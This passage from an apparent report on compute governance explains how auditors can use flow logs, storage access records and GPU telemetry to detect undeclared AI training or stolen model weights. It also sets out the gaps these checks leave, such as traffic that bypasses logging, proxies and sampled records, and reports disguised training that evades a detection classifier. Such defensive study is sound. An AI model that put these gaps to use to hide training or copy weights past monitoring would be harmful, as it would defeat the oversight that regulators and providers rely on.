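The last assumption can fail badly. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of machines trains alone for many steps and exchanges updates only occasionally. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calculates that a very large training run could use this method across sites that each have the computing power of at most 16 H100 GPUs and less than 40 megabits per second of traffic.

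To turn the figures into something that a flow log would contain, suppose that each training step takes ten seconds.

| What the two servers are doing | Data leaving each server per minute |
|---|---|
| Serving separate copies of the model | Little, apart from answers to users |
| Training together with a flat ring | About 158 GB |
| Training together with a hierarchical scheme | About 84 GB |
| Training together at under 40 megabits per second | Under 0.3 GB |
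| Training on one server only | Nothing for gradients |

A jump from almost nothing to 84 or 158 GB a minute at 22:10 would be hard to reconcile with the declaration. It wouldn't prove training, because companies also split very large models across servers to serve them, and those servers use all-reduce too. But a seven-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU, which removes the usual reason for splitting it. The party could still have an innocent explanation, such as a service that passes half-processed requests from one server to the other, so the auditor should ask for one.

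The timing of the traffic would help settle the question. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) measured the traffic of a 145-billion-parameter model within one training step and found that bursts of communication alternated regularly with pauses for computation. One-minute records combine several steps and lose this pattern. *SAKURAONE* (2026), which describes an AI cluster and its jobs, similarly warns that readings taken every 60 seconds may understate the peaks. With records every second, the auditor could look for a burst every ten seconds and check whether each one was near 14 or 26 GB.

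### How well traffic identifies a workload

The best evidence that flow records can reveal the structure of training comes from a commercial platform. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to diagnose slow jobs for a cloud provider that could not inspect its tenants' code. They copied packet information at the switches connecting the servers and turned it into flow records with addresses, sizes, start times and durations.

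The software first groups any GPUs that exchange data, on the assumption that GPUs in different jobs never do. It then uses the provider's map of the hardware to merge groups that sit on exactly the same servers. It identified 19 training jobs from one minute of flows on a cluster with 2,880 GPUs, and the researchers checked these jobs by hand with the tenants.

The software also identifies the kind of traffic each pair of GPUs exchanges. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next, so the flows between a pair have a constant size. Gradient exchanges are larger and split into flows of varying sizes. On five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, the software classified every pair correctly from one minute of data. It got 96% right without a final correction step, which relies on gradient exchange linking whole groups of GPUs. For another job of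 that size, the reconstructed timeline matched a detailed log from inside the job to within 0.3%.

Every job in Jiang and colleagues' tests was a known training job from a cooperative tenant, so their accuracy does not measure how often an auditor would confuse training with inference. Their timeline also depends on the timing of individual flows. AWS's one-minute totals might be enough to group GPUs into jobs, but they would not show steps that last a few seconds.

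Detailed records of encrypted traffic between users and AI services can also reveal which model is in use. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models and recorded the size, direction and timing of the encrypted packets. A classifier identified the right model with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the ten models), compared with 10% for random guessing.

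Measurements of bursts, which are runs of packets in one direction, gave 94.2% on their own, whereas the total volume of the response gave only 23.1%. The total is roughly what a flow record keeps, so an auditor with ordinary flow logs should expect a result much closer to 23.1%.

The set-up also made the classifier's task easier, because it only had to choose from a list of models whose traffic it had been trained on. When the researchers raised the number of models from five to twenty, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 92.2%. Rewording the prompts reduced accuracy more, from 93.2% to 69.5%.

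Agents also leave patterns in network traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues had teams of agents carry out ten kinds of task and identified the task from encrypted traffic about 85% of the time. When they trained the classifier on teams organised one way and tested it on teams organised another, accuracy dropped from 83% to 52%. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that individual agents also have recognisable traffic, and *Detecting Shadow AI* reports an F1 score of 0.866 for its classifier. (An F1 score combines the share of the classifier's identifications that are correct with the share of cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) An auditor could use such a classifier to decide which container to examine first, but these error rates are too high to support a finding without other evidence.

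### Traffic that flow records miss

GPUs in the same server exchange data over direct links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, and this traffic never reaches a network switch. If the engineer who opened the shell at 22:05 fine-tuned the model on one server's eight GPUs, the flow log might contain no unusual traffic between servers. NVIDIA's GPU monitoring software can report NVLink traffic, but it runs on the server, so whoever controls the server may be able to interfere with it.

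Some records can also miss traffic between servers. AI clusters often use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory directly. *OnePiece* (2026) explains that RDMA bypasses the part of the operating system's kernel that handles network traffic. A flow log generated in the kernel can therefore omit the gradient exchange, the largest flow in the job.

Network equipment can fill that gap. A common form of RDMA wraps its data in ordinary internet packets, according to *RDMACell* (2026), so Ethernet switches can still produce flow records for it. InfiniBand, a separate type of cluster network, has its own monitoring tools, and NVIDIA recommends tracking how much data each port sends. On AWS, flow logs cover the company's RDMA-style network adapter. These logs identify each end by its hardware address instead of its internet address, according to AWS's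 *Monitor an Elastic Fabric Adapter on Amazon EC2*, so the auditor needs a list that links the two.

Port counters do not record which job sent the data. *SAKURAONE* could not attribute its switch totals to single jobs, and in one case a second job on the same group of servers inflated them. The running example is easier because `chat-7b` has both servers to itself, and the counter on a server's own port covers only that server. The counters are cumulative, so the auditor has to subtract each reading from the next. Those on AWS's adapter restart whenever somebody resets the driver (AWS, 2025).

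Many switches examine only a sample of packets to save work. If a switch picks one packet in 1,000 at random, it has a 98% chance of missing a flow of 20 packets. A model's weights, at 14 GB, would fill about nine million ordinary-sized packets, of which the switch would sample roughly 9,000. Sampled records are therefore good enough to detect the theft of a model, but they are poor evidence that nobody sent a short command to a server.

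Encryption hides the content of most traffic that crosses the site's boundary. Cankaya and colleagues point out that this encryption often ends at a gateway inside the data centre, and they propose placing a recording device just behind it. The device would keep a hash of the traffic, the same kind of number as an image digest. An inspector could later demand the data behind randomly chosen hashes and have a secure facility check it. If the operator had misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching it. The device is an untested design, and it would not directly detect a hidden job whose results stayed inside the data centre.

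### Who is at the other end

Even a complete flow log can fail to identify who sent and received the data. In network address translation, a gateway replaces the internal addresses of many machines with one public address. An outside company that complains about an attack can report only that public address, so the auditor needs the gateway's records to find the machine behind it. AWS flow logs have optional fields that record the original addresses, which help when traffic passes through a gateway or when a pod's address differs from its server's.

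Clusters also reuse addresses. When Kubernetes deletes a pod, its address may soon belong to another pod, perhaps one from a different team, so the auditor has to find out which pod held the address at the time of the flow. That information is in the pod's status, which may be missing from the audit log.

Since June 2026, AWS customers have been able to add their own resource tags to flow records (AWS, *Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) Flow Logs introduces additional metadata*, 2026). The tags make it much quicker to match traffic to a job, but the customer writes them, so they are no more trustworthy than the label `purpose: serving`.

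Flow records are harder to use when a job reaches the internet through a permitted intermediary. Many companies block a job's direct access to the internet but let it download software packages through a proxy. The job's flow records then show connections to the proxy and nothing beyond it. The optional AWS fields don't help, because the proxy opens a new connection and the job's packets never carry the final address. The proxy's outgoing flow records contain that address but don't show which job made the request.

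To link a job's flow into a proxy with the proxy's flow out, the auditor needs the proxy's log of who requested what and when. Without that log, matching times and volumes may be enough on a quiet proxy, but on a busy one many jobs will fit the same outgoing flow. The proxy may also answer from a stored copy, which leaves no outgoing flow to match. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package repository. An auditor who finds only approved destinations in a job's flow log should therefore ask what each of them can forward.

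Cloud storage raises a similar difficulty. AWS can mark a flow's destination as S3, its storage service, but many customers use S3. A 14 GB transfer there could be a routine backup to the company's own account or a copy of the model sent to someone else's, and the flow record would look the same.

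## Storage access records

An auditor needs the storage service's own log to find out whether a 14 GB transfer to S3 was a backup or a leak, because that log can record the file and account behind each request. AI jobs use three kinds of storage that can keep such logs. An object store, such as S3, holds files (objects) in large folders called buckets. A program sends it a network request for each object it reads or saves. A shared file system appears as an ordinary disk on every server in the cluster. A registry stores models, datasets or container images for download by name and version.

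### One read of the model

Suppose the `chat-7b` weights are in an S3 bucket and each server fetches them when its pod starts. The example below, with invented values, shows what S3 might record for one fetch. The fields come from AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs*.

| Field | Value | What the field holds |
|---|---|---|
| `request_time` | 09:16:02 | When S3 received the request |
| `requester` | The role `chat-serving` | The identity whose credential S3 accepted |
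| `remote_ip` | Server A's address | The apparent address of the requester |
| `operation` | `REST.GET.OBJECT` | The action, here a read |
| `key_name` | `chat-7b/weights` | The object |
| `version_id` | Version 3 | The version ID in the request |
| `bytes_sent_size` | 14 billion | How much S3 sent back |
| `object_size` | 14 billion | The full size of the object |
| `http_status` | 200 (success) | The outcome |

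The two sizes match, so the server fetched the whole file. But programs often fetch large files in pieces, so a single load can produce hundreds of records that the auditor has to add up. For an upload, `bytes_sent_size` covers only S3's short reply, so the auditor has to use `object_size`.

The version field holds the version named in the request. If the program requested the weights by name alone, the auditor may have to work out from the upload history which version was current at 09:16. No field contains a hash of the object's contents, so to prove which weights the server loaded, the auditor needs a preserved copy of that version or a hash taken at the time.

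Many people or jobs can share a role such as `chat-serving`, but the record sometimes also identifies the individual. On its security blog, AWS decodes an example record whose requester field contains both a role and the email address of the person using it.

Google Cloud splits the same information between two logs. Its audit log can identify the account. Its usage log records the bytes sent and received and the client's address, but Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs* lists no field for the account, so an auditor who needs both has to match entries by object and time. The usage log also records when a request finished, whereas S3 records when it arrived, and for a very large file those times can be minutes apart.

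Azure's storage log can include a hash of the credential behind each request, according to Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference*. An auditor can use the hash to group requests made with the same credential without seeing the credential.

### Defaults and delivery

AWS, Google Cloud and Azure keep no log of individual reads and writes until the customer sets one up. The delivery terms below come from AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*, Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage* and the companies' related pages.

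| Log | Kept by default? | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail data events | No | Every five minutes |
| S3 server access log | No | Best effort, usually within a few hours |
| Google Cloud data-access audit log | No | Within seconds |
| Google Cloud usage log | No | Hourly |
| Azure Blob Storage log | No | Best effort |

"Best effort" means that the provider does not promise a complete log. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that a record may arrive long after the request, twice or not at all, though losses are rare. An auditor can therefore trust a server access log to show that a job read thousands of files, but shouldn't rely on it alone to show that nobody read one particular file. AWS's usage reports, which customers use to check their bills, may include requests missing from the log, so they provide a partial check. For about an hour after a customer turns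 logging on, S3 may not log some requests.

These logs are left off mostly because of their size, which is also the reason Google Cloud gives for its data-access logs. A job that reads ten million small images from an object store could generate ten million records on each pass.

Customers who turn on logging often limit it to save money. AWS gives the example of a CloudTrail log that covers one folder of images and records only writes. Such a log can't show who read anything, so the auditor should check the settings before interpreting the entries. The auditor also won't find reads and writes of objects in CloudTrail's searchable event history, even when the customer logs them, as AWS's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear in my CloudTrail Event history?* explains.

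CloudTrail is usually the better of the two AWS logs for an audit. It lets customers check whether anyone has altered a log file, which the server access log does not, and AWS notes that customers can delete server access logs at any time. However, the server access log includes object sizes and requests with invalid credentials, which CloudTrail does not.

Even if nobody turned on logging, totals of the data transferred may survive. Azure automatically measures how much data enters and leaves each storage account every minute. These totals don't identify a file or a user, but they could show that someone wrote about 100 GB at 22:40.

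### File systems and registries

Training clusters often keep datasets and checkpoints on a shared file system instead of an object store. Lustre, an open-source file system for large clusters, has a metadata server that tracks names and folders, while other servers hold the files' contents. Buisson (2017), in slides for the storage company DataDirect Networks, proposed auditing Lustre through the metadata server's changelog. His example entry shows when a file was created but not who created it. He wrote that a proper audit would also need the user, the client's network address, and every opening, closing and refused access.

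The changelog covers file names and metadata, so an auditor needs another source for the amount of data read and written. Lustre can count these bytes for each job if the client attaches a short tag to its requests. *Who ate my IOPS* (2024), a presentation on these counts, shows one tag with about 1.76 petabytes read and 99 terabytes written on a single storage target. The counts don't include file names, so an auditor who needs both has to combine them with the changelog.

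The tags may not exist either. Google Cloud's *Lustre commands* says the feature is off by default. VAST Data's *Job-ID Tagging* describes a similar option for another shared file system. That option takes the job number from an environment variable in the program's environment. This is convenient on a Slurm cluster, but whoever controls the job may be able to change the variable, so the tag is weaker evidence than the client's address.

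Some file systems also log repeated actions as one. On a system from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an operator can set an interval during which the log includes only the first read of a file by the same user and machine. HPE's *Common Features of Audit Logs for File System, Table, and Stream* gives an example in which three reads within six minutes produce a single entry. Training often reads the same data several times, and a long enough interval would make all those passes look like one.

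Registry records can be surprisingly thin. Hugging Face gives paying organisations three records that an auditor might expect to cover downloads:

- The audit log names the member behind each change to a repository or its settings, but the full list of events in Hugging Face's *Audit Logs* includes no downloads.
- A usage page shows how many bytes each member downloaded and the date of the last download. According to Hugging Face's *Download Analytics*, it doesn't record which repositories or files they were, and the company keeps the data for 90 days.
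- A paid add-on logs each download request for the models and datasets that an organisation publishes. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* lists the repository and the time among its fields, but no file name or version, and it replaces the user's identity with a hash that nobody can reverse.

None of these links a named person to a particular model file. If a member's total rose by 14 GB on the day that one hashed user fetched the model, the auditor would have reason to suspect that the member was that user but could not confirm it.

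### Checkpoints and the sixteen-GPU job

If the party's declaration is true, the storage records should show each server reading 14 GB of weights at the start and writing little afterwards. Even if the service saved every answer, at 10,000 tokens a second and about four bytes of text per token, it would write only about 3.5 GB a day.

A full training checkpoint is much larger than the weights alone. Many jobs use an optimiser (a rule for updating weights) called Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of the next update. If the weights take up two bytes each, the job usually also keeps a more precise master copy, since many updates are too small to register at two bytes. The master copy and the two averages take up four bytes each, so a full checkpoint needs:

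2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter

For seven billion parameters that is 98 GB, or seven times the size of the model itself.

If the pods began training at 22:10 and saved a full checkpoint every half hour, about 98 GB would arrive on the shared two-terabyte volume at 22:40, 23:10, and so on. The volume would have room for 20 checkpoints before the job had to delete old ones. A job may split each checkpoint into many files, so the auditor should add up writes that arrive together. Some inference servers also write a lot because they save intermediate results so they can resume long conversations. But those writes would rise and fall with demand, and they probably wouldn't repeatedly total 98 GB.

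Smaller or less regular writes prove much less, because the size depends on what the job chooses to save.

| What the job saves | Size |
|---|---|
| Weights, master copy and both averages | 98 GB |
| Master copy and both averages, without the two-byte weights | 84 GB |
| Two-byte weights only | 14 GB |
| Full state for a small set of added weights, 1% of the model | About 1 GB |

A 14 GB file could equally be a checkpoint or a backup of the model being served. A developer who fine-tunes only a small set of added weights might write 1 GB, which would be easy to miss among ordinary logs. A three-hour fine-tuning run might save nothing until the end, so the auditor would see a single write and no pattern. Many jobs save checkpoints to the server's own disks first, so the storage service's log contains only those that the job later copies to the service.

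### Which data a job read

The auditor lists the datasets that a job read by searching for reads made by the job's account, or from its servers' addresses, while the job was running. The list is likely to be incomplete because servers keep local copies. A job may fetch a dataset once and then read it from a local disk fifty times. A restarted container may reload the model from a cache, and a server that already has an image need not download it from the registry again. The number of reads in the log is therefore a minimum. An auditor who can access the caches may find evidence in them, as investigators did in OpenAI's July 2026 case.

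If a company uses one data-loading service to fetch files for every team, all the teams' reads appear under the service's account name. Google Cloud lets a program attach a job name to each storage request, and the audit log includes that job name. The program supplies the job name, so it helps only if the company is cooperating.

An auditor may also need to know whether someone opened the test data before an evaluation, since a model that has trained on the questions will score too well. This requires a record of every read of the test files since they were uploaded. If the customer turned on logging a month later, the reads from that month will be missing. Google Cloud's audit log also omits access to public objects, so it would not show reads of a public benchmark in an open bucket. Even a complete log covers only one copy of the test data, and well-known benchmarks have many copies online.

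### Who copied the weights

An auditor can search for large reads of the weights by any account other than `chat-serving`, but this would miss a copy made from inside a pod, where someone with a shell may be able to use the pod's own credentials. The record would then look like a routine load. Container events can help distinguish the two, because a routine load normally follows a container start. If `chat-serving` read 14 GB at 22:49 with no restart, and a flow record shows 14 GB leaving for an outside address from 22:51, the auditor has strong grounds to suspect a leak. But if the weights were already on the server's disk, copying them would leave no read in the storage access records.

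A copy within the same cloud can leave better records. Google Cloud logs a copy as both a read and a write, and the read entry can name the destination bucket. On AWS, the server access log goes only to the bucket's owner, so a company would not receive the log of an upload to someone else's bucket. CloudTrail can also deliver a record to the account that made the request, if that account logs data events for buckets other than its own. Neither AWS log helps if the person used a credential from an outside account.

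Google Cloud's storage access records omit the account and IP address when a signed-in user downloads an object through a web browser outside the Google Cloud console. An auditor can see that the download took place but needs another source to identify who made it.

### Linking data, runs and models by hash

Hashes can connect these separate records. When a training run starts, its software can create a provenance record containing the hash of every dataset file, the code version and the hash of the starting weights. When the run saves a checkpoint, the software adds that file's hash. An auditor can then hash the weights that `chat-7b` is serving, find the run that produced a file with the same hash, and look up which data the run declared.

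The software under audit writes this record, so it has the same weaknesses as any application trace. An auditor can check it against the storage log. The log should show that the job read each declared file and wrote each checkpoint at about the stated time, and a large read of a file that the record doesn't mention needs an explanation. The date of the record matters too. Many teams keep these records in MLflow, a tool for tracking experiments, which AWS offers as a hosted service. CloudTrail can log calls to that service, though not by default, and an auditor could use those logs to find out whether someone created an entry during the run or the week before the audit.

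As with image digests, matching hashes are very good evidence that two files are identical, whatever their names. A mismatch is much less informative, because compressing a dataset, correcting one typing error or converting a model's weights to a smaller number format also changes the hash. An auditor who searches for a banned dataset by hash will find exact copies but miss any that somebody re-encoded, perhaps for ordinary technical reasons. To find those, the auditor has to compare the contents.

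Matching hashes also can't prove that the declared data was the only data used in training. To check that, the auditor would have to repeat part of the training from a saved checkpoint and compare the results. But small differences in how GPUs order their arithmetic often prevent an exact match.

### From "read" to "trained on"

A storage log shows access, but many programs open files without training on them. IBM's *File audit logging events' descriptions* lists `cksum`, which computes a checksum, among the commands that produce an "open" event. Backups and searches also read files. A careful team may even read the test data to remove matching examples from its training data, which would leave much the same record as cheating.

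The pattern of reads and writes can help show whether a job trained on the data it accessed. If the job copied a folder once and wrote nothing afterwards, the log shows little more than that the job had the data. If it read the same files repeatedly all night and wrote 98 GB every half hour, by far the most likely explanation is that it trained on them, though it might have skipped some of the files it opened.

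## Accelerator telemetry reported by the machine

The storage and network records suggest what data entered and left the two `chat-7b` servers. An auditor can use readings from each GPU's driver to find out how hard the sixteen GPUs worked in between. Programs get these readings through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), and operators often collect them with Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), NVIDIA's software for monitoring many GPUs at once. The readings describe the chip's physical state and contain none of the customer's code, data or weights, so a provider can collect them without inspecting the customer's work.

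### What NVML reports

Rahman and Tajdari used nine NVML readings in their study of hidden training. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation can supply them, and taking a reading every second does not measurably slow the job.

| Reading | What it measures |
|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of the last sampling period in which any program was running on the GPU |
| Memory utilisation | Share of that period in which the GPU was reading or writing its memory |
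| Memory used | How much of the GPU's memory programs have reserved |
| Power draw | Watts |
| Temperature | Heat of the chip, which follows power with a delay |
| Core clock | Speed at which the arithmetic units run |
| Memory clock | Speed at which the memory runs |
| PCIe sent and PCIe received (two readings) | Data passing between the GPU and the rest of the server |

GPU utilisation is the most often misunderstood reading. It measures the share of time that a program is running on the GPU, not the share of the chip in use. The H200 has 132 groups of cores, and a program that kept one of them busy would produce a reading of 100% while the other 131 were idle. The reading also stays high when a running program is waiting for data from another GPU, which is why it stayed normal in NVIDIA's example of the deteriorating network link.

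A week of 100% utilisation could come from either serving or training. A low reading is more informative. If the GPUs showed 0% from midnight to six, they did no computation in those hours, provided the readings are genuine.

Memory utilisation also measures time, so it can be low when the memory is full. The amount of memory used does not reliably distinguish training from inference, even though training needs more. Training all the weights of `chat-7b` takes 112 GB if each GPU holds a complete copy (98 GB for a full checkpoint and 14 GB for the gradients), whereas the weights alone take 14 GB. But inference servers commonly reserve most of the GPU's memory when they start, to store intermediate results for the conversations they handle, so an H200 with 125 of its 141 GB reserved could be doing either job.

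Power is usually the best guide to how hard the chip is working, because arithmetic takes energy, but the accuracy of power readings is uncertain. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), NVIDIA's documentation gives an accuracy of ±5% for power readings on the Fermi and Kepler chips of the early 2010s, and none for the energy counter in the A100 generation. Rahman and Tajdari checked the power readings of one desktop GPU against a smart plug at the wall. With ordinary workloads, each extra watt in the NVML reading corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the wall. This supports the desktop GPU's readings but doesn't establish the accuracy of an H200's.

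For many questions, the pattern of the readings matters more than their exact level. Suppose `chat-7b` began training at 22:10 with ten-second steps. Power would probably dip once per step while the GPUs waited to combine their gradients, and readings taken every second could show these dips, which one-minute flow records could not. Power might also fall for longer at 22:40 and 23:10 if the job paused to save its checkpoints. If an auditor found these longer dips at the same times as the 98 GB writes, records from two different systems would fit the same explanation.

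### Profiling counters

Engineers who want to speed up a program need far more detail than NVML provides, so they use profilers, such as NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, to read counters inside the chip. *Optimas* (2026), which describes a system for speeding up GPU programs, collects more than 1,200 of these counters. *Warpline* (2026) uses a smaller set that covers the activity of the tensor cores (the units that multiply matrices), memory traffic and the reasons parts of the program had to wait.

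With that much detail, an auditor could see which operations a job performed, but collecting it slows the job down. *Argus* (2026) measured the delay that different tools added to a small GPU program that takes 38 microseconds to run. A tool that only recorded the program's timing added 1.2 microseconds. Detailed profiling added between 3.9 and 12.9 milliseconds, or 100 to 340 times the program's own running time, which makes it impractical to run continuously on a working service.

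Engineers therefore tend to profile a short sample or make a separate run, as *Warpline* does. This is fine for finding a bottleneck in one's own code, but in an audit somebody has to arrange the profiling, and a party with something to hide could run an innocuous job while it takes place. An auditor who arrives afterwards will almost never find profiling counters from the period in question.

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses profiling counters to check a party's claim about the size of its model. According to the published code (sept-usc, *Wave*), the software searches for a model that would produce the observed counters but violate the claim. If the party says that its model has at least seven billion parameters, and the software finds a smaller model that fits the counters, the claim fails. The software can also check a claimed maximum size. The researchers tested claims set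 25% below and 25% above the true size, on two consumer GPUs and the H100.

An auditor could use *Wave* to check whether `chat-7b` has seven billion parameters, but the software was not built to detect training. Rahman and Tajdari report 87–93% accuracy at distinguishing families of inference workloads, which is a different task from checking a model's size. They put the overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so an answer that normally takes two seconds would take between 26 and 108 seconds. A provider could therefore run the check occasionally but not continuously.

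DCGM can report a few of the chip's internal counters while jobs run normally. One measures the share of time the tensor cores are active. This is a much better measure of work than GPU utilisation because tensor cores perform matrix multiplication, which accounts for over 90% of a language model's arithmetic in analyses cited by *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026). *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) combines this counter with the core clock to estimate what fraction of its peak speed a chip achieves. If the tensor cores were active 45% of the time and the clock ran at 90% of the speed assumed in the peak figure, the estimate would be about 40% of peak.

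### Estimating the computation

That fraction is one of four numbers an auditor needs to estimate how much computation a job did:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × fraction of peak achieved

The operations are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part, known as floating-point operations, or FLOP. The H200's peak speed is 989 teraFLOP/s (989 trillion operations a second) for numbers stored in two bytes. If `chat-7b` ran for seven days, or 604,800 seconds, and achieved 40% of the peak, the estimate is:

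16 × 604,800 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 3.8 × 10²¹ operations

To convert this into an amount of text, the auditor needs the number of operations per token. For each token, the forward pass uses about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass adds about four more, so training uses about six.

| Use of the sixteen GPUs | Operations per token | Tokens in seven days |
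|---|---|---|
| Training | 6 × 7 billion = 42 billion | About 91 billion |
| Inference | 2 × 7 billion = 14 billion | About 273 billion |

The auditor can't tell from the week's energy total alone whether the job was training or inference, because either could have produced it. Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy is hard for a party to fake, because training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. The argument is sound, but an auditor can use it only if they know how many tokens the job processed, and NVML does not count tokens.

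The service's own logs may supply that number. Processing 273 billion tokens in a week means about 452,000 every second. If the logs show that `chat-7b` generated 10,000 tokens a second, its answers account for only about 2% of the computation. Long prompts could explain the rest, since the model also processes the user's text, but there would have to be about 44 prompt tokens for each answer token. That ratio might be normal for a service that answers questions about long documents, but it would be odd for a chat service, in which case the auditor should ask to see the prompt sizes.

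The least reliable factor in the estimate is usually the fraction of peak speed achieved. An auditor who mistook a GPU utilisation of 100% for that fraction would get 9.6 × 10²¹, two and a half times the correct figure. The peak speed depends on the number format, and doubles if the job uses one byte per number instead of two. Separate estimates for the periods before and after 22:10 on the third evening are better, because an average over the week would obscure any change.

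Regulators use totals like this to decide which models need closer attention. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The week's work on `chat-7b` is about 1/2,600 of that. At the same pace, the sixteen GPUs would take 50 years to reach the threshold, and reaching it in 90 days would take about 3,250 H200s. Rahman and Tajdari note that a US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

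The auditor doesn't need telemetry for this comparison, because the provider's bill gives the number of chips and the hours. Even running at their full two-byte speed all week, the chips would have done less than a thousandth of 10²⁵ operations. The auditor can therefore determine from a bill whether one small job could have crossed the threshold in a week, but not whether the model has crossed it, because the law counts all the computation used to train the model, including work on other machines and in earlier months. The law also excludes inference, so for a cluster large enough to cross the threshold, the auditor still has to determine how much of the computation was training.

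### Detecting training from the readings

Rahman and Tajdari tried to detect training from NVML readings alone. One simple approach is to measure how many operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory, since training performs many. But of the 286 non-training configurations they tested on an H100, 101 (35%) fell in the range typical of training. Processing a prompt with a language model matched training almost exactly, though generating an answer token by token did not, because the chip is then mostly moving data. An auditor who relied on this measure alone would therefore mistake many ordinary services for training.

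They instead studied how the readings change over time. They recorded the nine readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the data-centre H200 and B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The recordings totalled about 117 GPU-hours.

They cut each recording into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each window, such as the average power, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell in a regular cycle. They then trained a random forest on labelled examples. This classifier combines the results of 400 decision trees, each of which sorts a window by comparing its features with a series of cut-off values.

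The main results, on runs held back from the classifier's training, were:

- The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly.
- It flagged 98.9% of the windows that came from training. This share is the recall.
- It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other windows. This share is the false-positive rate.

Shortening the windows to five seconds hardly changed the classifier's accuracy. A version trained only on undisguised workloads averaged 97.6% accuracy on kinds of workload that were not in its training data.

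When a classifier was trained on examples from just one GPU model, its accuracy depended heavily on which model was used. A classifier trained on one data-centre model was consistently more than 90% accurate on another, but one trained on a consumer model was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre models, which is worse than chance. Rahman and Tajdari consider this weakness irrelevant to governance, because a regulator could collect examples from many models. When they trained on eight models and tested on the ninth, accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99.4%. This supports their argument for NVIDIA's chips, but they did not test chips from AMD, Google, Amazon or Huawei.

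*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reaches a similar result with a different method. It uses power readings from a single GPU. Its software had examples of only one kind of work, training models from the Llama family, and measured how far other work departed from them. Training Qwen models, a different family, was close to the examples, while inference and training an image classifier were further away. Training BERT, an older type of language model, was near the boundary. The experiment is small, but it suggests that the difference between training and inference isn't peculiar to Rahman and Tajdari's workloads.

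The classifier's accuracy may not fully carry over to `chat-7b`. The experiments included the H200 and trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but each run stayed on one server with up to eight GPUs, and `chat-7b` has two servers. More seriously, the experiments did not test inference for many users at once, which is what the party has declared. Demand from many users makes power rise and fall in ways that a test with one stream of requests may not reproduce. Before relying on the classifier, the auditor should run it on a few services known to be genuine and see how often it raises an alarm.

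### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the 867 training runs. In each of five rounds, they devised new disguises and then retrained the classifier on examples of them. The classifier detected every disguise it had already been trained on, which is encouraging but not a realistic test, since a real adversary would not supply examples.

A harder test divided the disguises into 20 families and withheld one family at a time. The table gives the average detection rates for the withheld families.

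| Disguises withheld from the classifier's training | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| All families designed without knowledge of the classifier | 95.2% on average |
| All 20 families | 92.2% on average |
| Families that used several GPUs | At least 99.6% |
| The two families designed with full knowledge of an earlier classifier | 43% and 87% |

Before retraining, the classifier detected some disguises in the last two families as little as 6% of the time. A regulator using such a classifier would have strong reasons to keep its details secret and retrain it often. Rahman and Tajdari treat theft of the classifier as a disaster scenario, which seems right for most cloud customers. The risk looks less remote with the largest AI companies, which could build a similar classifier from the published code and data collected on their own GPUs.

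The high rates for several GPUs are the most useful result for auditing large training runs, because those runs need many chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the rates partly to traffic between GPUs over NVLink. None of their nine readings measures that traffic, so the classifier must have detected its indirect effects on readings such as power. The two researchers also tested only disguises built with a standard machine-learning framework, and a more skilled adversary might disguise a workload better.

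### How much to believe an alarm

Even with a false-positive rate of 3.06%, most alarms can be false when undeclared training is rare. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 runs that customers have declared as inference, and 1 in 100 is training. The classifier would flag about 99 of the 100 training runs. It would also flag 3.06% of the 9,900 actual inference runs, or about 303. Of the 402 alarms, 99, or about a quarter, would be correct.

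In Rahman and Tajdari's own tests about 97% of alarms were right, largely because most of their runs were training. The same error rates give very different results as the share of training changes:

| Share of runs that are really training | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% |
| 1 in 2 | 97% |

A provider can tolerate three false alarms for each true one if it only asks the customer about the flagged run. It needs other evidence before cutting the customer off. It can also set the classifier to flag a run only at a higher estimated probability of training, but the classifier will then miss more training runs.

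The published rates apply to 30-second windows, but the calculation treats them as rates for whole runs. A week contains 20,160 such windows, so at a rate of 3.06% an honest service would set off about 600 false alarms on each GPU. An alarm in a single window is therefore not enough to justify action. Requiring alarms in most windows in an hour, for example, would remove the scattered errors, but not those from an honest job that resembles training all week. Rahman and Tajdari's figures don't show how common such jobs are.

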